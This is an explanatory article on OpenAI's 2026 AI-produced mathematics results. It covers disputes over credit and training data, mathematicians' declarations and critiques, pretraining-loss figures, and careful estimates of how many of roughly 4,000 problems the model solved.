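Buckmaster took the training date of August 28 as an admission that OpenAI had used data from after his breakthrough. The date doesn't show this, because a model that begins training in late August may learn from text collected much earlier. It also doesn't show whether the text includes customers' work.

OpenAI's statement to the New York Times addresses training directly. It covers the two months before September 9, back to early July, which includes the crucial weeks. But it concerns only Buckmaster's prompts, not Alpöge's, and leaves out most of the pair's year of work. OpenAI had been less certain in its statement the previous day, which covered both men.

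OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, but people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Whether the pair's data was eligible for training therefore depends on which products, plans and settings they used, which neither side has made clear. If it was eligible, an auditor with access to the training data could search it for distinctive passages from the drafts. Finding none would largely settle the matter in OpenAI's favour. A match would show that the model had been trained on the work, but not that this training was necessary for its result.

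TNW noted in September that no independent process had tested either account. None appears to have done so since, and the two sides have announced no settlement. In their November paper, Alpöge and colleagues still refer readers to Buckmaster's statement for his account of the dealings with OpenAI.

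## Why did OpenAI seek advice from outside mathematicians?

Mathematicians had complained about OpenAI's scholarship for four months before the company announced it was taking outside advice. In May, after its model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American that there were "very similar ideas in the literature that weren't credited". She said that a human who knew of those ideas and left them out would have committed professional malpractice. OpenAI's next large release led to an accusation of research misconduct.

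### The ten results of August 1

OpenAI put the cost of its August results at $2,000, which covers the tokens but not the training of the model, an early version of Astra. The company called the ten results "a selection" and did not say how many problems the model had tried.

| Subject | New result |
|---|---|
| Sphere packing | A tighter upper limit on how densely equal balls can fill a space of many dimensions |
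| Error-correcting codes | A much tighter upper limit on the size of a code in which any two words must differ in a given number of places |
| Sofic groups | Some groups are not sofic, meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate them in a particular way |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | The conjecture is false |
| The permanent | Computing it takes more arithmetic than anyone had proved before |
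| Quantum games | If two players who share quantum entanglement cannot always win a game, their chance of winning many copies at once shrinks exponentially |
| Closest vector problem | Even a rough approximation to the nearest point of a high-dimensional grid is hard to find |
| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | The largest volume, in every dimension, of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it |
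| Ramsey numbers | The largest fully connected network that avoids a triangle of one colour grows faster than exponentially with the number of colours |
| Extremal graph theory | Answers to two of Erdős's problems about how many links a network can have while avoiding certain patterns |

Along with the papers and Lean proofs, the company published the model's narration of its thinking for each problem.

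Specialists spent the next few days reading the nearly 250 pages. They found that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without citing them properly, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. The sphere-packing proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator, which the AI-written paper presented as original. Miller said that OpenAI was ignoring earlier work "in a deliberate way" and that the pattern pointed to research misconduct.

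The second complaint was about the result on sofic groups, whose key step combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned by the result at first, but found it less novel when he read it as he would a human's paper. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the earlier ideas, and he blamed the company's "big PR machine" for the claim that nobody had made progress on these problems for at least a decade. OpenAI later corrected that wording. A spokesperson said the company was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper.

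Miller's example is a serious lapse, but two cases out of ten are weak evidence that OpenAI was deliberately omitting credit. A model trained on thousands of papers can reproduce an argument without any record of its source, and the staff who prepared the manuscript may not have recognised it. A Lean proof does not help here, because it does not show who thought of a step first.

Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, at first called the sofic result "creative and at the same time elementary". By September he suspected a more serious problem than a missing citation. 新智元's *OpenAI再爆惊天丑闻，窃走20年成果，顶级数学家怒了* (2026) reports that he and his collaborator Gábor Kun noticed that the proof closely matched an unusual approach they were still developing, and that Thom and colleagues had discussed unpublished details with ChatGPT for months. Thom asked OpenAI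 whether those conversations had entered the training data and whether the model could look them up while working. Mark Sellke, a researcher at the company, replied in one line that this had not happened.

The Chinese outlet presented the theft as fact in its headline, but its article does not establish that it happened. The model could have learned much of the approach from the 2019 paper. Thom would have a stronger case if the proof contained details that he had written only in ChatGPT. But he had to rely on OpenAI's account of what it trained on, as did Buckmaster, who had raised the same question about his Codex sessions that week.

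### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians had already proposed rules for such releases. In September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and others met at Leiden University to discuss the mechanisation of mathematical research. A working group of 16 then spent eight months drafting the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), which it published on June 2. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and 4,445 people have signed it.

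The working group asked mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, to take responsibility for the correctness of their papers, and to search for sources that an AI system has failed to credit, saying so in the paper if they cannot find them. It wanted professional societies to insist that results still go through peer review, with blog posts and press releases only as a supplement, and to oppose training AI on authors' work without their consent. The group did not call for a ban on AI, but it wanted governments to regulate the industry and pay for public computing.

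The group asked less of the companies. It said that any collaboration between mathematicians and industry should meet the standards mathematicians expect of one another, and that employees should be free to speak openly about company policy. It also noted that mathematicians have a recognised voice in public policy but "no comparable role" in corporate decisions that increasingly affect their field.

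Rodrigo Ochigame, a member of the group, gave the unit-distance result as an example of the problem. In an article that the newsletter Silicon Reckoner quotes, Ochigame objected to closed access to the model, inadequate attribution, and secrecy about the methods and resources used. OpenAI's August release addressed some of these objections by including a cost and the model's narration. But the model remained closed, and OpenAI again published the results first on its own website.

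OpenAI wrote on August 1 that it had "deep respect" for the signers' concerns, but it disagreed with them about authorship. The declaration reserves credit for humans, and OpenAI argued that naming a human author for a proof that an AI system had generated entirely would misrepresent how the proof came about. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998, gave the declaration's passage on credit as a reason for not endorsing it, according to Silicon Reckoner.

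### The Fields medallists' statement

The 25 medallists published their statement three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Tao wrote that it grew out of a week of discussions among them, and regretted that they had no time to consult others as the Leiden group had done.

Tao's signature was especially significant because he had been one of the best-known optimists about AI in mathematics and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months before. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that by September Tao was calling the video "that infamous advertisement" and complaining that companies were racing to build powerful autonomous systems "regardless of their actual value to society". The same week, other mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics, which they had been planning since before the Navier–Stokes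 news.

The medallists called the companies misaligned, a term AI researchers use for a system that pursues something other than what people want from it. Solutions to famous problems used to be a good sign that understanding had advanced, they argued, but companies now pursue them for their own sake. Once AI can produce solutions in bulk, a growing number of them no longer shows that anyone understands more.

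TNW's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, an article about a post by Gowers, explains that several celebrated AI results are counterexamples. Someone looking for a counterexample can keep guessing until something works. A counterexample can settle a question without giving much insight into why the conjecture failed, although a good one may also reveal a new method.

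The medallists also thought the race could do lasting damage. Mass-producing "true/false" answers, they wrote, "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". An unsolved problem gives people a reason to develop methods, and solving it removes some of that reason. Companies that rush to announce results leave no time to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work. Others then have to do this, and if no mathematicians are willing, an AI's ideas "would never become fully alive".

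Students could lose the most from this. Supervisors often choose a problem because a student will learn useful skills by working on it, and the answer may matter less. If an AI system publishes a solution first, the student can still work through the problem but can no longer build a thesis or a reputation on solving it. The medallists expected other professions to face the same difficulty, because years of training teach people to ask new questions as well as answer old ones.

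It is too early to know whether AI is leaving mathematicians with less to work on. OpenAI's August post lists five papers that build on the unit-distance disproof, including one that refutes another well-known conjecture for the real numbers. At least in that case, an AI's answer gave people more to do. But established researchers wrote these papers within about two months, so they offer little evidence about whether the next generation will learn to do such work.

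The medallists opened their statement for others to sign, and more than 7,200 people had signed by September 16. Hairer counted nearly 8,000 signatures by September 22, so at least nine-tenths of them came in the first five days. The Leiden Declaration had collected far fewer over several months.

### The case against the statement

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains replies by mathematicians who agreed that understanding is what matters but disliked the statement. The first is by Timothy Nguyen, who works on AI at Google DeepMind, one of the competing companies. He predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well".

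Nguyen argued mainly that mathematicians have repeatedly changed their minds about what counts as understanding, and even as a proof. They began with geometric constructions, moved on to symbolic calculation and numerical algorithms, and eventually accepted proofs that rely on computers. The classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood. Nguyen saw no reason to treat a computer-checked AI proof differently, and thought a flood of such proofs would be useful because it would force people to decide what is worth understanding.

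This fits the medallists' account of how a proof becomes common knowledge, through years of talks and simplification by people other than its discoverer. AI proofs can go through the same process, but they may arrive by the hundred without anyone who understands them and wants to explain them, as a human discoverer does.

Nguyen also compared mathematics to navigation. Finding a ship's longitude was once a great scientific challenge with large rewards, and nobody regrets that satellites now do it. He wrote that if celebrated problems turn out to be easy for a machine with enough computing power, that is itself a discovery. The comparison works well for an engineer who only needs to know whether a theorem is true, but less well for a research mathematician, whose goal, according to the medallists, has always been understanding.

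M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, wrote the second reply. He was "completely dissatisfied" with the statement because of what it left out. He thought it naive to complain that large corporations have different aims from mathematicians, especially when Tao and others had spent years encouraging colleagues to work with AI. He added that universities and journals have long rewarded people for the number of papers they produce, and that it would be strange to build such a system and then blame machines for being good at it. He wanted the medallists to use their prestige to change how the profession hires and promotes people. He also saw no reason to assume that AI would become extremely good at proving theorems but stay poor at the rest of mathematics.

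Doğan's criticism is hard to answer because the statement contains no specific demands. The medallists wrote that mathematicians, companies and society must address the issues urgently, but did not say how. They conceded that the profession would have to adapt.

In his blog post *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agreed that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn a great deal from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that two nth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another when n is greater than 2. He started with cubes and wrote down the differences between neighbouring ones, then the differences between those differences. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 give 7, 19, 37 and 61, then 12, 18 and 24, then 6 and 6. He noticed that repeated differences of nth powers always end in a constant,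 n × (n − 1) × … × 1. This did not prove the theorem, but when he met the subject again in class he understood it much better than he otherwise would have.

Gowers refused to sign mainly because the medallists had ranked problem-solving below understanding. In his view, mathematicians fall along a spectrum. Some mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps, while others mainly want understanding and use problems to reach it. He leans towards the first group and did not want to tell a large fraction of his colleagues that their temperament was wrong. He also feared that the argument would split the profession.

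AI is no less of a threat despite his objection, because a machine that solves problems first takes away the goal of someone who loves solving them. Gowers had felt something similar in his own research group, which studies how humans find proofs in order to teach computers to do the same. Language models learned to prove interesting theorems without the group's insights, so it lost one of its main purposes. He disclosed that OpenAI had given him free and early access to models but had never paid him. Four days after his post appeared, the Advisory Group named him as a member.

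In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) wrote that the medallists had offered no argument for their claim that the people who control AI will largely determine whether it helps or harms mathematics. He expected AI to bring enormous benefits to economics, including many that economists cannot foresee, but he found it disturbing that fewer economists might carry the discipline's ways of thinking in their heads.

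### OpenAI's motives

In its September announcement, OpenAI said it sought advice from outside mathematicians because the model had progressed surprisingly fast. The company added that responsible deployment also mattered beyond mathematics, because mathematical discoveries can have a wide range of applications.

Hairer, who had signed the medallists' statement, wrote that the group began with OpenAI's response to it. The company's earlier behaviour supports his account. It had published results in May and August without an outside group, and when critics objected in August, it said it was already meeting normal standards. Ten days after the statement, it was publicly taking advice. But the model had also solved most of its hundred problems during those weeks, so OpenAI's explanation may be true as well. A company can perhaps ignore a few specialists' complaints about ten results, but it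 needs people in many fields to read more than a hundred.

Others suspected that OpenAI mostly wanted better publicity. The blogger Reece (2026) thought the company had realised it had rushed out its Navier–Stokes result, so that the controversy, including the dispute over credit, overshadowed the achievement. He called the September post "a good reset". Months earlier, Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, had suggested a financial motive in *End of Civilization News*. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and that hundreds of billions depended on how investors compared their technology. He thought this largely explained why they spent so much on Erdős's conjectures and on publicising their successes.

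Hairer called OpenAI's effort to engage with mathematicians "belated and minimal" and expected AI companies to use whatever the group said for their own publicity. He argued that mathematicians should answer anyway. They had complained about poor scholarship, so they could hardly refuse when a company asked how to do better, whether or not it asked in good faith. He thought refusing would also have given OpenAI an easier publicity win, since it could have portrayed them as "out of touch luddites". Hairer had also signed a statement that called on companies to act, and he thought it would be hypocritical to back out at the first chance to talk to one.

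Jérôme Buzzi, a mathematician, objected in a comment on the post that AI companies could easily have hired academics to help them meet academic standards if they had cared about them, and that mathematicians would do better to organise among themselves. He is right about basic failings such as missing citations, which OpenAI did not need nine eminent outsiders to explain. The release of a hundred results at once is a harder problem. Wood told The Harvard Crimson that the field had no established norms for handling AI output of this kind, and a company's employees could not set them for everyone else.

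OpenAI seems to have had mixed motives. It published the Navier–Stokes proof within three days of finding it, but held back the later results for at least two weeks while it took advice, even though rivals could have solved some of the same problems in the meantime. It also accepted a group that could criticise it in public, which a company interested only in publicity would probably have avoided. But it announced the number of solved problems on September 21, before anyone outside could examine the proofs, and the Leiden group had warned against using blog posts in this way. OpenAI also asked for advice on how to present results it already had. That could help with attribution and rushed writing, but not with the medallists' main objection, which was that companies were using open problems as a benchmark at all.

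## What is known about the model that began training on August 28?

OpenAI has said that the model began training on August 28, compared it with another of its models, and shared a chart of scores on open problems and some details about how the model produced its proofs. It has not disclosed the model's name, size, training data, or training method.

OpenAI wrote on September 8 that the model was "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", its flagship product at the time, and did not limit this claim to mathematics. In a thread on X the same day, OpenAI (2026) called the model a "next-generation model" and reported "a step-function improvement on many benchmarks", meaning a sudden jump. It did not name the benchmarks, and it published only mathematics scores that day.

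### A test made of open problems

Tests of mathematical ability normally use questions whose answers the testers already know, and GPT-6 Astra was already close to the maximum score on them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the post that introduced the model, reported a score of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard questions from Epoch AI, so a stronger model could gain at most two points there. Open problems have no such limit, which is probably why OpenAI measures its models on them despite the Fields medallists' objection.

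The September 8 post included a chart of the results. According to Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), a short Chinese news report, the August 28 model solved up to nearly 48% of a selected set of open problems, almost three times Astra's best score, which must have been a little over 16%. OpenAI linked to this chart in the September announcement when it wrote that the pace of progress had surprised its own mathematicians.

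The 48% success rate depends on which problems OpenAI selected and how it judged success, since open problems have no known solutions to check against. On the roughly 4,000 problems behind the October release, the model's success rate was far lower. The gap between the two models is more informative than the 48% figure, as long as both had the same time and tools.

### Solving problems during training

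During training, developers periodically save a copy of all the numbers inside a model. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model, so developers can run it on some computers while training continues on others. They usually give successive checkpoints the same tests to see whether the model is still improving.

OpenAI wrote in September that training was "ongoing", and that it had moved its Navier–Stokes agents to a "further trained version" when one became available. The August 28 model is therefore a series of versions, at least two of which worked on Navier–Stokes. The versions behind the October release may have been much stronger than the one that started on that problem.

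It is also unclear what kind of training began on August 28. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by a pseudonymous forum commenter, cites outside estimates that the largest pretraining runs take three to four months. OpenAI put the August 28 model to work on the Millennium problems after four days. The company may have been further training a model it had already pretrained, but it has not said so. If it was, most of the work of building the model came before August 28.

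### One agent and one prompt

OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for Navier–Stokes. For almost all of its 372 October results, it used a single agent and a single prompt per result, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Staff chose a problem and wrote a request, and the agent then worked alone. For Navier–Stokes, staff had moved agents between problems and passed ideas from one group to another.

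The wording of the prompt can still make a big difference. A prompt might contain only the statement of a conjecture, or it might also suggest that the conjecture is false and name a promising method. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), an analysis of the October release, found that OpenAI had published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders cannot tell how much help the model received with the rest. OpenAI could also have sent a single prompt several times before one agent succeeded.

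OpenAI says the average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of ChatGPT that uses more computing on each question than the ordinary service. An hour of thinking is not a standard unit, so Leech and colleagues could make only a very rough conversion to tokens and dollars.

| Work | Output tokens | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| One of the ten August results, from an earlier model | Not published | About $200 on average |
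| An average October result | 1–20 million | $100–$1,000 |
| Navier–Stokes | About 130 billion | Several million dollars |

By these estimates, Navier–Stokes took between 6,500 and 130,000 times as many tokens as an average October result. Leech and colleagues conclude that OpenAI cannot have used 10,000 agents for the ordinary results.

The three-hour figure is an average over results, so it presumably excludes failed attempts. If each of the roughly 4,000 problems took three hours, the total was about 12,000 hours, or 32 per result. That would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, the upper end of which is comparable to the cost of Navier–Stokes alone. The true totals could be higher or lower, because an agent may give up early on a hopeless problem or spend far longer on it.

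### The ten reasoning summaries

A model of this kind writes out its reasoning before it answers. The full text, called a reasoning trace, includes the ideas the model tried and abandoned. OpenAI released accounts of the model's reasoning for the ten proofs whose prompts it published. Leech and colleagues object to calling these accounts "reasoning traces" because they are compressed summaries of the model's attempts at each problem.

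If an average result took 1–20 million tokens, its full trace would be roughly 750,000 to 15 million words long. Hardly anyone would read all of it, but a specialist could search it for a paper's title or the first appearance of a key idea. That would help settle complaints about credit like those that followed the August release. A summary is much less useful for this because it can leave out the relevant passage.

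OpenAI also published the model's narration for all ten of its August results. It released ten summaries in October, but they cover less than 3% of the results.

### The fall in pretraining loss

On November 22, OpenAI published internal measurements of how well its models predict data. The measurements cover pretraining only. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a model to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques are mostly ways to harness that intelligence. He released the measurements because he wanted developers to base shared safety standards on them, although this would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

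The measure is called log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". One does the same for every token in a test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

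L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

Suppose a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%. The negative logarithms are 1.61, 0.69 and 0.11, and the loss is their average, about 0.80. A lower loss means better predictions, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero.

OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of the values. The last column below converts each loss L into e^(−L), the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigned to the correct token.

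| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing "groundbreaking results in mathematics" | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

These small differences compound over a long text. A model with a loss of 0.76 assigns a correct passage of 100 tokens a probability about three million times higher than a model with a loss of 0.91 does.

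METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. The researchers left OpenAI's latest internal model out of the calculation, so an unreleased model does not account for the acceleration.

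The acceleration may partly reflect a slow period before it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post on the data, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they appeared almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from models that reason before answering. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied the accumulated research and computing power all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, similarly described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together. If this is right, OpenAI was catching up, and the loss may not keep falling so fast.

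The measurement itself may also be unreliable. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, its models may have improved more before 2026 than the curve suggests. The uncorrected change would exaggerate the acceleration but would not explain the fall during 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

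### Did better pretraining produce the proofs?

Pachocki linked the falling loss to mathematics, writing that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking results. He also thought that AI could bring a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. The calculation by Cotra and colleagues is about how fast the loss fell and does not depend on any link to mathematics.

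It is not certain that Pachocki meant the August 28 model. Aubard (2026) notes in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* that he did not name the model at 0.76. An internal OpenAI model had already disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May, and an early version of Astra produced the ten results of August 1. "Groundbreaking results" could describe either of those or the September proofs.

Loss also misses much of what a model needs to find a proof. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, but Pachocki raised the same problem. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland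 and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledged, including that loss does not account for advances outside pretraining. Pachocki also wrote that a model's written reasoning does not lower its loss, so loss cannot measure what a model gains from hours of thinking about one problem.

Two older OpenAI models show how large this gap can be. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The August 28 model could have improved on Astra through reinforcement learning, better pretraining, or both. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed unless OpenAI publishes the model's loss and says how it trained the model after pretraining.

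Nobody seems to have known in advance how good at mathematics a model with a given loss would be. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki's forecast for the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore extrapolated from a few models, not based on an established rule.

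### Can anyone outside OpenAI use it?

OpenAI credited the October release to an "internal frontier model" and linked those words to the September 8 post, which connects the release to the Navier–Stokes proof. It said it was "working to responsibly release the model that produced these results", but it has not since publicly identified any product as that model.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, is the obvious candidate for the August 28 model. From the labels on Pachocki's chart, gw guessed that either GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining had solved Navier–Stokes. The chart includes both GPT-6.2 Astra and an unnamed internal model with a lower loss, so it does not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is the August 28 model. Even if GPT-6.2 Astra and the August 28 model share their pretraining, different training afterwards could make one much better at mathematics.

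OpenAI has also credited later proofs to internal models. It has not said whether those were further-trained versions of the August 28 model or new ones.

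## How many problems did the model solve, and out of how many tried?

OpenAI published 372 results from roughly 4,000 problems the model tried, a success rate of 9.3%. About 234 of the results are full solutions, or 5.9% of the problems tried. Two other widely circulated figures, "more than 100" and 722, are counts of different things.

The figure of 722 refers to manuscripts, which OpenAI's repository sorts into 372 "families", one for each result. A family can contain a main finding, supporting arguments or alternative proofs, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026).

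The family on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems, contains at least four manuscripts. One proves the conjecture, and the others prove some of its best-known consequences without relying on it. Mathematicians had also studied those consequences as open problems, so this family could count as one solved problem or several. The total of 372 depends on how OpenAI counted such families.

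In September, OpenAI announced that the model had solved more than 100 problems. The 372 results it reported in October also include some that made substantial progress without settling the question, according to Slashdot. The September figure is therefore best compared with the 234 full solutions among them.

The total also grew because the model kept working. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that it produced more proofs while mathematicians debated the earlier announcement. The Unique Games proof is dated September 23, and others have dates up to the day of the release. These may be the dates when the model finished writing the papers, so OpenAI could already have counted some of the results on September 21.

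### Full solutions and partial progress

Leech and colleagues, citing OpenAI, report that 63% of the results are full solutions and 27% solve special cases. That works out to about 234 full solutions, 100 special cases and 38 others.

A special-case proof covers only some of the objects in the original question. For example, one result proves the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium problem about geometric shapes defined by equations, for a highly symmetric class of shapes called CM abelian varieties. The remaining tenth presumably consists of improvements such as a tighter upper limit on the work needed to multiply large tables of numbers, where the best possible limit is still unknown. TechSpot counts advances related to three of the five Millennium problems that were still open, but the release doesn't contain a full solution to any of the three.

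Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples. Some mathematicians had suspected, after earlier AI successes such as the unit-distance result, that the models were mainly good at finding counterexamples.

### Withdrawals and revisions

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three on October 7 because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. That left 719 of the original 722 manuscripts. OpenAI also revised fourteen others within days, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

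Three withdrawals barely affect the success rate. Even if each manuscript had been the only one in its family, 369 results would remain, or 9.2% of the problems tried. But some results depend on others. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether a computer can always determine if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results in the release. An error in either could invalidate all the work that uses it.

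OpenAI has said it will add more formal proofs to the repository. These will increase the number of checked results but not the number of problems solved.

### Fields

*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, gives complete counts for two fields as of October 7. The last two columns and the row for other fields follow from those counts and the overall totals.

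| Field | Results | Manuscripts | Share of results | Manuscripts per result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical computer science | 40 | 73 | 11% | 1.8 |
| Combinatorics | 37 | 50 | 10% | 1.4 |
| All other fields | 295 | 599 | 79% | 2.0 |
| Total | 372 | 722 | 100% | 1.9 |

The guide also lists 26 selected results from logic, quantum computing, probability and other subjects, so the release extends well beyond the areas closest to computing.

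*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) examines 38 results on especially prominent problems. Nine are in number theory and related geometry, and the rest range from graph colouring to mathematical physics. The model's best-known results therefore span several fields, but because Xie chose them for their prominence, they do not show each field's share of the whole release.

### Who chose the problems?

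OpenAI's staff chose the problems. The company has not published a selection rule or a list of the problems the model failed to solve.

OpenAI also has not defined "long-standing" for the September count. For the ten results of August 1, its criterion was no progress on the main result for at least a decade, which critics disputed. Nothing indicates that OpenAI applied the same criterion in September, and in its October post it dropped the word and referred to "new mathematical results".

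The problems in the release vary widely in age. One result concerns Hilbert's sixteenth problem, which David Hilbert posed in 1900. The release also includes the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, and Thomas Courtade and Gowtham Kumar's conjecture about how much information survives in noisy data, which dates from about 2013. Without ages for all 372 problems, readers cannot tell how many had been open for 50 years and how many for ten.

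The choice of problems affects the success rate as much as the model's ability does. The rate would rise if staff left out problems they considered hopeless, and would probably fall if they included every famous conjecture. Epoch AI avoids some of this difficulty by having mathematicians contribute the open problems in its collection and by publishing its selection criteria. It looks for problems that matter to mathematicians, and says it does not select them for being difficult for AI.

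### The success rate

The rate depends on what counts as a success. The table uses OpenAI's figure of about 4,000 problems throughout.

| Success means | Number | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | About 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof by October 10 | About 156 | 3.9% |

The bottom row is the most cautious, but it understates the model's success because many results without a Lean proof may also be correct.

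All three rates are approximate. If OpenAI rounded the number of problems and the true number was between 3,500 and 4,500, the rate for published results would be between 8.3% and 10.6%. The calculation also divides the number of families by the number of problems, though some families settle more than one problem.

The rate is per problem, not per attempt. If the model has a 2% chance of solving a problem each time it tries, its chance of solving it at least once in five independent tries is

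1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

A success rate of 9.3% could therefore mean that the model solved about one problem in eleven on the first try, or that it usually failed but had several tries at each problem. OpenAI says that almost every result came from a single prompt, but that could be true in either case.

Leech and colleagues contrast the October rate with 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The 45% probably comes from the same September chart for which Yicai gave a figure of nearly 48%. That chart covered a selected set of problems, and the 4,000 may have included many harder ones, so the lower October rate does not necessarily mean the model got worse. A mathematician cannot safely use either figure to estimate the model's chance of solving a new problem without knowing which set the problem resembles.

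### Why the number tried matters

Suppose a company announces that its model has solved 100 open problems. If the model tried 200, it solved half of them, and a mathematician with a similar problem would have good reason to try the model on it. If it tried 10,000, it solved 1%, and the mathematician should expect it to fail. The 100 proofs are equally valuable in both cases, but the model is much less reliable in the second.

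The number tried also affects how much to trust proofs that nobody has thoroughly checked. Suppose the company's reviewers mistake 1% of failed attempts for valid proofs. With 200 attempts, only about one of the 100 announced solutions would be wrong. With 10,000 attempts, the reviewers would announce about 100 solutions even if the model had solved nothing.

With 4,000 attempts and 372 announced results, the same 1% error rate would make about 37 of the results, or one in ten, false. The 1% is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real rate. Results with a formal proof largely avoid this problem because the checker rejects failed arguments.

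OpenAI did not say how many attempts it had made when it published its ten August results. The programmer Simon Willison noted the same day that there was "no news" on how many problems the company had spent money on without solving. He considered the release fairly transparent otherwise, but he also wanted to see the prompts.

The pseudonymous Mastodon mathematics account theHigherGeometer (2026) later quoted "inside sources" as saying that OpenAI had tried something like 500 problems to get its ten solutions, and calculated a success rate of about 2%. The post links to the mathematician Frank Calegari's blog, but the original claim was only "word on the math streets of SF", so the figure is hearsay. OpenAI had also called the ten results a selection, so the model may have solved more. Comparing this 2% with the 9.3% in October therefore cannot show that OpenAI's models improved fivefold.

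### Importance and depth

The counts are good evidence of the model's breadth, since it produced results in dozens of fields, mostly with a single agent. But they don't measure importance. The Unique Games Conjecture counts as one result, and so does a strategy for building a six-square shape called Snaky within 21 moves in a game resembling noughts and crosses.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) sorts open problems into tiers by significance, based on mathematicians' opinions. The tiers range from results of moderate interest within a subfield to major breakthroughs. OpenAI has not published a similar rating of its 372 results.

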